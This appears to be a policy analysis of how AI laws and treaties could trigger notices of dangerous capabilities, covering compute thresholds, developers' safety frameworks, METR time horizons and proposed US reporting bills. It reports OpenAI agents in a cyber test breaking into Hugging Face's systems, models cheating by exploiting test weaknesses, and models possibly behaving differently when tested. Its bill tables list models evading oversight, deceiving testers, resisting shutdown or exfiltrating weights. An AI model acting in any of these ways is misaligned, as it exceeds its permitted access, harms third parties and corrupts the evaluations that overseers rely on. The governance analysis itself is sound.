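In distillation, a smaller model learns from examples that a larger one produces. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes DistilBERT, an early case that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance using 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. The larger model's developer may have declared its training run, but a regulator cannot tell from that declaration who later trained a smaller model on its output. The EU's definition of training compute includes computation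 used to generate training data, which helps when one company makes both models. But a company that learns from a rival's model may be unable to find out how much compute the rival used.

Tools can extend what a model can do without any further training. Hooker gives the example of a model that can search for current information, or read whole books that a user supplies with a question. A model that never learned a laboratory method may be able to follow it from a document.

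Letting a model compute for longer when someone uses it can also make it more capable. The simplest method is to try repeatedly. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem, each attempt is independent, and a program can recognise a correct answer. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.98^*n*

which is 87 per cent for 100 attempts. This works well for finding a flaw in software, because the attacker can test whether an exploit works. It works less well for designing a pathogen, because checking each attempt would take laboratory work.

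*Beyond Training* (2026) finds no duty tied to the computation used to run a model in any of the training-compute regimes it compares. It suggests that an ability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a system that samples and reasons for longer. These figures are illustrative, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that performance levels off as computation per task grows. Without further research, a model of GPT-4's level might gain little from 100,000 times more computation per task.

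Regulators could add computation during use to the training total, but the combined figure would depend on how customers used the model, which the developer cannot know when it plans the training run. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* raises the possibility of a second, lower training threshold for systems that rely heavily on computation during use. Even with that threshold, the developer would have to predict how people would use its model.

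### What a 10^25 threshold misses after two years

A fixed threshold also weakens as developers learn to train more efficiently. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years

compute needed = original compute / *r*^*t*

If *r* is 3, a developer can match a model that took 10^25 FLOP two years later with 10^25 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If *r* is 6, the developer needs 10^25 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. At 7 million dollars per 10^25 FLOP, the run would cost about 780,000 dollars in the first case and 190,000 dollars in the second, even if chips get no cheaper. The smaller run would take eight days on 1,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

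The 6-fold estimate comes from Ho and colleagues. They assume that a model's capability score depends on its training compute and on the quality of its methods:

capability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* represents better methods. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, comes from three families of Llama models. Among leading models, *b* rose by an estimated 0.297 a year. The natural logarithm of the compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, each year, which is roughly a sixfold reduction. But *k* differed between model families, and the plausible range for the yearly reduction runs from none to fiftyfold.

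Other methods give different yearly rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3-fold a year from the falling cost of running open models, whose weights anyone can download, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute, and gives a weighted average of 60-fold and a median of 16-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites published estimates whose uncertainty ranges together run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its own best guess is 10-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

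| Estimate | Annual reduction | Compute to match a 10^25 model after two years | Time for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^23 | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^22 | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^21 | 7 months |

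The estimates vary so much partly because companies often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks soon become so easy that they no longer separate good models. Developers may also tune a model to do well on benchmarks without making it equally good at real work, which would make progress look faster than it is.

Small developers also may not get the full benefit of newer methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that these methods helped much more in larger training runs. Epoch AI notes that one newer design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If this pattern continues at larger scales, measurements from the biggest models overstate what someone can do with 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which are an obvious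 way for a small developer to catch up. A range of about 3-fold to 10-fold seems reasonable for planning, though the evidence does not rule out values outside it.

This arithmetic describes how little compute someone needs to match an existing model. A new ability may still appear first in a large run that its developer has to declare, and the declaration would then give governments some time before others can obtain the ability without declaring anything. With efficiency improving 3-fold to 10-fold a year, an ability that first required 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^25 after one to two years. It may spread sooner, because people can download models without training them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that frontier abilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year.

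### Harmless declarations and missing ones

Some runs that must be declared produce harmless models, and some models may gain dangerous abilities without any run large enough to declare. Moving the threshold usually reduces one of these errors and increases the other.

Hooker's example of a threshold that was probably too low is the 10^23 threshold in Biden's executive order. The biology model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it about sixfold, but models of this kind did not seem decidedly riskier than earlier ones. Declarations of general models are likely to increase quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Hooker had worried that high thresholds would have little practical effect because they applied to almost no existing model, but the EU now seems more likely to have too many declarations than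 too few.

A model with dangerous biological abilities could also go undeclared. According to Heim and Koessler, specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less training compute than general-purpose models. Hooker adds that a developer could avoid the executive order's lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data, much as an army can avoid giving notice by dividing an exercise. Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model, could work with biological sequences although they made up less than half of its training data.

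Declaring a harmless model takes some paperwork from the company and some attention from the regulator, whereas missing a capability could be far worse. Regulators therefore have good reason to accept many unnecessary notices, provided that sending one does not automatically bring heavier duties. Lowering the threshold every year to keep pace with efficiency, which the same reasoning seems to favour, could require inspectors to watch many ordinary computing sites. One treaty proposal listed in *How to Catch a GPU*, for example, would regulate training from 10^22 FLOP, and the cluster of 1,000 chips described above could finish such a run in about seven hours. A lower threshold would also not help detect abilities that come from tools or longer computation during use.

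Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than every model above a constant level of ability. They suggest the threshold could then follow the frontier, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest known run. Hooker would instead select the top 5 to 10 per cent of models each year, using several measures of risk. Both methods keep the regulator's workload manageable. But an ability that was dangerous last year is still dangerous when better models exist, and a threshold that rises with the frontier stops covering models with that ability. Hooker's ranking also depends on measurements of other companies' models, so a developer could not be sure before training whether it had to give notice.

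### Predicting a particular ability before training ends

Compute is poor evidence of whether a finished model will be able to break into networks or help make a weapon, which is what a regulator would like an early notice to show. Erben and colleagues report that compute can help predict average performance across many tasks but is unreliable for individual ones. Hooker found the same unevenness in earlier research, where code generation had improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute while some other abilities improved erratically.

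Even when a model's general level is known after training, its ability at a particular task remains uncertain. On a benchmark of software repairs, the scale built by Ho and colleagues predicted too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably because companies concentrate on different skills. Two developers could therefore declare the same compute and produce models with quite different abilities to attack computer systems.

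Even the developer may be surprised by what a training run produces. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and saw this as a disaster. This is an outsider's opinion, but if he is right, one of the most experienced companies used a very large amount of compute without getting the coding ability it wanted.

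Forecasts also miss changes of method. Ho and colleagues calculated that extending the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress in general ability. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and the error was probably larger for the mathematics and coding tasks that their training targeted.

This limits what the Commission can learn from a notice sent before training. The forecast scores a company may submit to contest its classification are fairly weak evidence, and the Commission should expect to revisit them once the model exists. The Commission can still learn from an early notice when to prepare an evaluation and which company to ask.

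### Attaching duties to the developer

Some of these gaps would close if a duty applied to a whole company and covered everything it built. GPT-5 shows why this might work better. Its final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks its total development compute, including experiments, was probably larger. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. A company-wide measure would have risen along with the ability of OpenAI's models, while the size of the declared run fell.

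The California and New York laws are partly developer-based, because they identify developers by the largest model they have trained and by their revenue. But California still requires a developer to publish a report on a new model only if that model exceeds 10^26 FLOP. A covered company could release a better model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train without having to publish this report. A fuller developer-based rule would require any company that had trained one very large model to report on all its most capable systems, whether their improvements came from pretraining, reinforcement learning, distillation or new tools.

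Such a rule would not cover a small company that spent a few hundred thousand dollars to match the previous year's best model, or an individual who improved an open model at home. It would probably work best against surprises from the largest developers, which are also the most likely to develop a new ability first.

It would also need a rule about when each report is due. Under quarterly deadlines like those the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, a dangerous new ability could go unreported for up to three months.

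## 2025 to 2026: developers announce that a capability threshold has been reached

A duty to report a new ability needs an event to trigger it. The largest AI developers have written procedures for deciding when a model has become dangerously capable, and since May 2025 they have announced several of these decisions. The announcements resemble achievement-triggered declarations, except that each developer sets its own thresholds and judges its own models. They also show that developers may be unable to say when their own models attained an ability.

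### How OpenAI defines a threshold

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that twelve AI companies published policies on catastrophic risk after a 2024 summit in Seoul. New laws increasingly base reporting requirements on these policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
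| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal |
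| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Two careful testers could easily disagree about "meaningful", "novice" or "many". Under the last definition in the table, a model can also reach the threshold months after it gains the ability. Suppose that in January a model begins producing a new generation every four weeks, and OpenAI reads "several months" as four. The model meets that test in May, though it may have been just as able in January.

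In a December 2025 post, OpenAI described High cyber capability differently, as developing working exploits for unknown flaws in "well-defended systems" or meaningfully helping with complex, stealthy intrusions. That seems harder than automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, so a model might meet the framework's definition before it meets the post's.

OpenAI chooses in advance certain test scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, but it decides whether the model has done so by making what it calls a holistic judgement from all the evidence. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, says that some tests can help rule out a capability but cannot establish that a model has it.

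OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of a Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company disputes this and says the team remains.

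The *Preparedness Framework* contains no general promise to tell a government that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI promises to publish test results for major deployments, but crossing a threshold does not by itself trigger publication. If OpenAI kept a Critical model for its own use, the framework would not clearly require it to tell anyone outside the company.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

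As of May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* linked capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of protections against misuse and theft. The company could release a model under the ordinary level, ASL-2, only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model that had passed a threshold needed ASL-3 protections and a further assessment to confirm that these were enough. A reader commenting on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* explains that the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer had to approve any finding that a model was below a threshold. Anthropic also promised to notify a relevant US government body if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection.

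This promise was close to an achievement trigger, but it depended on Anthropic finding that a model needed stronger protection. The company could reach that finding while still unsure what the model could do.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and now lists capability thresholds in a table of recommendations for the whole industry, alongside the protections it recommends for each. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that the company had found its earlier thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected. On 2 April, Anthropic published a clearer definition of its threshold for AI research after readers questioned its wording about AI doubling the rate of progress.

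Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels, which mark the abilities that call for its strictest precautions. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. Google DeepMind (2025) says it runs early-warning tests and applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level. The company itself decides whether a model has reached one. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

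According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, Google DeepMind has committed to share information with the appropriate government authorities if it assesses that a model presents an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety. Because the commitment covers only unmitigated risks, the company can conclude that a very capable model needs no report if it believes its safeguards work. A foreign government might still want to know that the model exists, because safeguards can fail and thieves can remove them from a stolen copy.

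### Treating a model as over the line

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It was concerned that the model might help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic called the new protections precautionary because it had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the threshold. It said it had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could no longer do so.

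OpenAI took the same approach that July with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. OpenAI made both announcements at release, so their dates are weak evidence of when the abilities appeared.

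OpenAI issued its first warning about GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, while the model was still in development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI based this conclusion on tests "over the past few days" and the views of experts. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

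On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, newly public flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

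In expert-led assessments, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. Whether these results meet the definition depends on how one reads it. One browser and one operating system are "many" systems only if one counts all the computers that run them. OpenAI judged the evidence as a whole, and it had little reason to read its own rule narrowly once it had decided to add protections. A government that wanted to avoid giving notice under a treaty could insist on the narrow reading.

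On 1 September, OpenAI declined to say exactly when Astra would become widely available, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It began releasing the model on 3 September but limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. An outside government that had waited for the formal designation would have had two days to prepare before the release.

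Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The company judged that the model had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for help with new ones.

### The date of attainment

| Model | Date | What the developer announced | What the date marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | ASL-3 protections, threshold not ruled out | Release |
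| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | Treated as High in biology and chemistry | Release |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Treated as High in cybersecurity | Release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | Critical cyber capability not ruled out | The day after an internal conclusion |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 September 2026 | Critical cyber capability reached | Publication of a judgement based on further tests |
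| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not | Release |

None of these dates marks the day a model first became able to do something. Training changes a model in millions of small steps, and developers test only some of the resulting versions. The ability may have appeared at any time between the last test the model failed and the first it passed. A developer that tests once a month can know the date only to within a month.

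The finding about Opus 5.5 is even weaker evidence of when the threshold was first reached, because it concerns one model at its release. Anthropic had used special protections against the same general danger since May 2025, and an earlier Claude model may have been the first to give such help. The announcement is more like a status declaration than notice of a new achievement.

If a law had required developers to report a Critical cyber capability within 14 days of attaining it, OpenAI's deadline for Astra would have depended on what counted as attainment. The report would have been due on 20 August if attainment meant the conclusion OpenAI reached on 6 August, and on 15 September, twelve days after the release began, if it meant the designation announced on 1 September. If it meant the moment when training first produced the ability, the deadline might have passed before anyone ran the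 test.

OpenAI has not been entirely consistent about the first of these dates either. Its post of 7 August dates the conclusion to the night before, while OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) dates the determination to 7 August. The one-day difference hardly matters here, but it would be a third of the time allowed under a 72-hour deadline.

It is also unclear how much Astra changed between the two announcements. OpenAI continued some work on the model in August, so it may have improved, but the company attributed its firmer conclusion to more evidence and additional tests. A deadline that runs from the formal finding would then give more time to a developer that investigates slowly.

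The consequences of a finding can add to the temptation to delay. The *Preparedness Framework* required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. This complies with the framework only if those requirements count as the specified safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

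An incident had already prompted some of the restrictions. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, though Astra had not taken part in the attack. The August determination added a requirement to monitor Astra whenever it used tools. Someone watching only for a slowdown in OpenAI's work could not have told whether a new capability or an accident had caused it.

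### An invented threshold of 40 hours

A numerical threshold looks easier to apply than a phrase such as "many hardened systems". The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. A treaty could require notice of any model with a horizon of at least 40 hours, or one working week.

METR published figures of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures differ in how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting a weakness in the test instead of doing the task. METR considered none of them robust. The developer would owe notice under either of the two higher figures, but not under the lowest.

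An invented example shows how scoring can have such a large effect. A model attempts a 40-hour task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, cheats four times and fails three times.

| How the testers treat cheating | Successes | Success rate | At least half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 3 of 10 | 30 per cent | No |
| Left out | 3 of 6 | 50 per cent | Yes, just |
| As success | 7 of 10 | 70 per cent | Yes |

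Each method has a reasonable defence. A model that cheated did not do the work, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its ability to do it. But the model might have succeeded if cheating had been impossible, and for a regulator worried about hacking, finding a hole in the test software may itself be evidence of a dangerous skill. If cheating always counts as failure, a developer whose model cheats more will find it easier to stay below the threshold.

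Drafters could choose one method in advance, much as American and Soviet negotiators eventually defined a test "in an ABM mode". That would make the notice predictable, but the measurement could still be inaccurate. Drafters would also have to specify the tasks and revise them as models improve, and each revision could move an unchanged model across the threshold.

### Three successes in ten attempts

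A model can break into a network on some attempts and fail on others, so even abilities that seem pass-or-fail may need a scale. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that testers can safely attack. In 2026 it reported that a model had completed one of them in 3 of 10 attempts.

A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts runs from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the model's true success rate might be as low as one in fifteen or well over half. If a threshold required success at least half the time, a score of 3 in 10 would miss it, but a model with a true success rate of exactly 50 per cent would score 3 or lower about 17 per cent of the time.

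An attacker may need only one success, and a model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Defenders may notice failed attempts and block later ones, so the real chance could be lower. But an attacker who fails against one network can try another. It therefore seems right to count a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts as able to complete the range if the rule is meant to warn governments of danger, though that rate would be too low for a rule about whether the model is dependable enough to sell as a security product.

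If a single success counts as attainment, the date also depends on how many attempts the tester makes. A developer whose model succeeds 30 per cent of the time has about a one in three chance of seeing no success in three attempts, and could then honestly report that the model had never completed the range. A workable rule would fix the number of attempts, the time and tools allowed, and the number of successes that trigger notice. It would probably still need some tolerance for borderline results, as the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests did for slight, unintended breaches.

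Models may also recognise that they are taking a test and perform differently from how they would in real use.

### Declaring a decision

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by declaring that it cannot rule out a capability. The *Frontier Governance Framework* confirms that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold on this basis, without direct evidence that they had reached it. Nobody can say which day Astra became able to break into hardened systems, but people at OpenAI reached a conclusion on the evening of 6 August. Such a decision usually leaves minutes and messages that a regulator could later examine.

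When a developer declares as a precaution that a threshold has been reached, it may be uncertain whether the model has reached it, but the decision to declare has a date. A law could require notice within 72 hours of that decision. This duty would have an activity trigger, because the company's decision is an activity, even though the notice would concern a capability.

The company would still control when it decided. It could put off the meeting or ask for more research, which OpenAI's framework allows when the advisory group wants further evidence. Drafters could limit the delay by linking the decision to a test score. For example, a score above an agreed level might start a 14-day period, after which the developer must give notice unless it has shown that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy worked somewhat like this, since a model had to be clearly below the thresholds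 before the company could release it with ordinary protections.

Precaution can also make declarations less informative. In the December 2025 post, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High cyber capability. This is sensible when preparing safeguards, but if every developer declared every new model on that basis, governments could not tell which models needed urgent attention. Separate categories for "cannot rule out" and "has reached", like the two stages of the Astra announcement, would preserve some of that information.

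A declaration is more believable when making it brings added expense. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored, and the determination about Astra extended that monitoring to more of the model's work. A company is unlikely to accept this expense if it doesn't believe its model has the capability. But the expense also gives a less careful company a reason to avoid finding that its model has reached the threshold. Publicity could encourage companies to declare, since announcing that a model is exceptionally good at finding software flaws also advertises it to the security industry.

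OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, has since proposed more measurable capability thresholds, shared across the industry and based on perplexity and other evaluations. Developers would show that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses a threshold. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and a developer can calculate it repeatedly during training, so a crossing would have a fairly exact date. But perplexity is closely related to the loss figures that link training compute to average performance, so it is an equally poor guide to a particular ability such as attacking a network.

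### Announcing a test and reporting its result

A duty to run and announce evaluations would give the government different information from a duty to report their results. A law of the first kind would only require developers to test each new model at fixed points and tell the government when they do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes suitable points. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers.

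The government would then learn that the model existed, which tests the developer was running, and when. It could ask to send an observer, or prepare its own tests. It could also detect some violations, because if customers were using a model for which the government had received no announcement, the developer would have to explain why. The duty would apply equally to weak and strong models, so an announcement would not be an admission that a model was dangerous.

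Announcing the tests alone would not reveal what they found. If OpenAI had announced in early August only that it was testing Astra's cyber abilities, as it does for other models, officials might have had no reason to treat Astra differently.

A duty to report test results would cover only the tests that a developer chose to run. Biden's executive order had this gap until the government issued guidance on testing. Of the twelve policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine covered how often to evaluate models and seven covered elicitation, meaning the effort to draw out a model's full ability. A developer that tests rarely or with little effort can truthfully report reassuring results. OpenAI's framework treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

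Officials would therefore need the report to include the score and describe the test, including the number of attempts, the tools and time allowed, how cheating was handled, and the version of the model. The version matters because a product that refuses dangerous requests may contain a model that could carry them out. OpenAI's published results on the newer browser flaws came from Astra with the special access that OpenAI gives to defenders, and the ordinary product would probably have scored lower. An accurate report on the ordinary product alone could therefore have left out the capability.

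With both duties in place, failing to report by the due date is itself a breach, as it would be if every missile test required a report. Officials can also apply their own standard to the figures. A government that received all three of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol could judge for itself whether the model had passed 40 hours, instead of relying on a notice that depended on someone else's choice of how to score the cheating.

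## 2026: reports of dangerous capabilities and notices between governments

OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves when to announce what their models can do, and they tell everyone at once. In June 2024, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a more discreet procedure in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. A developer or outside tester who found evidence of a dangerous capability would report it to a central coordinator, which would pass important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that could study the danger and prepare for it. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary.

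The idea resembles a custom in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. The custom fits AI capabilities less well, because the developer often can't repair the problem alone. For example, if a model can help someone get past the checks on orders for synthetic DNA, the firms that sell the DNA have to improve those checks. They need the warning, ideally before somebody else trains a model with the same ability.

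The same month, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues asked Congress in *Message Incoming* (2024) to set up a hub for voluntary reports of AI failures, accidents and security breaches. They opened by asking what a laboratory would do if it found a new dangerous capability in its model. Two years later, members of Congress introduced bills that would make some of these reports compulsory.

### Seven days to report a capability

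The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, would require a developer to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of the date on which it "knows, or reasonably believes" that something on the bill's list has occurred. Three items on the list concern what a model can do, although the title mentions only incidents.

| What the developer must report | Capability or event |
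|---|---|
| A model trying to evade oversight, deceive testers, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access | Event |
| Theft of model weights, a credible attempt at it, or a model trying to copy its own weights out | Event |
| Ability to materially help attacks on important software or infrastructure | Capability |
| Unprompted ability to materially speed up or automate AI research | Capability |
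| Ability to materially help people obtain chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | Capability |
| A near miss that something other than the developer's safeguards prevented | Event |
| Anything the Secretary adds by regulation | Either |

The capability items have achievement triggers and are much broader than START I's clause on throw-weight. A developer that came to believe its model could seriously help attackers would have to report this even if nobody had misused the model. The bill also avoids some of the difficulty of dating an achievement. The developer must state, at least approximately, when it discovered the capability, but need not state when the model acquired it.

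However, no clause requires the developer to test its models, so a developer that never looked for dangerous abilities might have nothing to report. The item on AI research may also miss a model that speeds up research only when researchers ask it to. That is the normal way to use such a model, but the model has arguably not shown the ability "unprompted".

The reporting threshold for cyber abilities is fairly low. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, so it would probably have had to report that model and most of its later flagship models. Much would depend on the Secretary, who would have 180 days after the bill became law to decide which models and developers it covered.

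H.R. 9477 also addresses self-incrimination, a concern that helps explain why states avoided duties to declare forbidden weapons. Courts could not admit a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate or punish that developer. The government could still use a report to prevent a danger or to enforce the reporting duty, and anyone could sue the developer using evidence obtained elsewhere. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains why companies might want this protection. A candid report reveals what engineers knew and when, which would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next accident.

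The protection would limit how Commerce could use a report. If a developer reported that its model could help make a biological weapon, Commerce could act against that danger but could not use the report to justify new rules for the developer. A developer that failed to report would risk a penalty of up to $2 million a day.

### Seventy-two hours to report an incident

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, sets a shorter deadline for a shorter list. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or begun to do so. They would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, counted from when they learned enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

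- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident
- loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

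If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. An incident triggers each of these duties.

H.R. 9925 would require a developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, both over the previous three years, to retain a licensed verification organisation. The verifier would report to the government at least every six months. It would also have seven days to send an extra report if it determined that protections it had found adequate no longer were, for instance because of "emergent model capabilities". If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend work on the model. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one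 90, unless the Secretary renewed it on a fresh finding.

It makes sense to give this duty to the verifier, which has less reason than the developer to keep quiet. But the seven-day report depends on safeguards as well as capability, so a verifier that thinks a very capable model is well protected owes no extra report. Google DeepMind's promise to share information about unmitigated risks has the same gap.

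Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending would also have to send a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A company that sent one on 30 June could wait until the end of September to report a capability it discovered in early July.

The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so as training became more efficient, models the bill did not cover could have dangerous abilities.

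### California's law and the bills' prospects

California's law, already in force, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The federal bill uses most of California's definition of a critical safety incident but widens it. California counts a loss of control or a theft of model weights only if it results in death or bodily injury.

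| Rule | Capability triggers | Event triggers | Main deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9477 (bill) | Help with cyberattacks, AI research or weapons | Evasion of control, weight theft, near misses | 7 days |
| H.R. 9925 (bill) | None for developers, indirect for verifiers | Weight theft, catastrophic harm, loss of control, deception | 72 hours for developers, 7 days for verifiers |
| California (in force) | None | Similar, but some only if someone is hurt or killed | 15 days |

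The risk summaries that California requires from the largest developers may mention new capabilities, but finding one does not by itself start a reporting deadline. Of the three texts, only H.R. 9477 requires a developer to report a dangerous capability promptly, simply because the capability exists.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9477 on 25 June 2026, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed no further action as of 20 July.

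H.R. 9925 has sponsors from both parties and went to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that its main sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined AI package might reach a vote in December. As introduced, the bill would bar states from adding their own incident-reporting duties, so the federal 72-hour deadline would probably replace California's 15-day one. On 19 November his Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined a revision that would preserve more protective state laws. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

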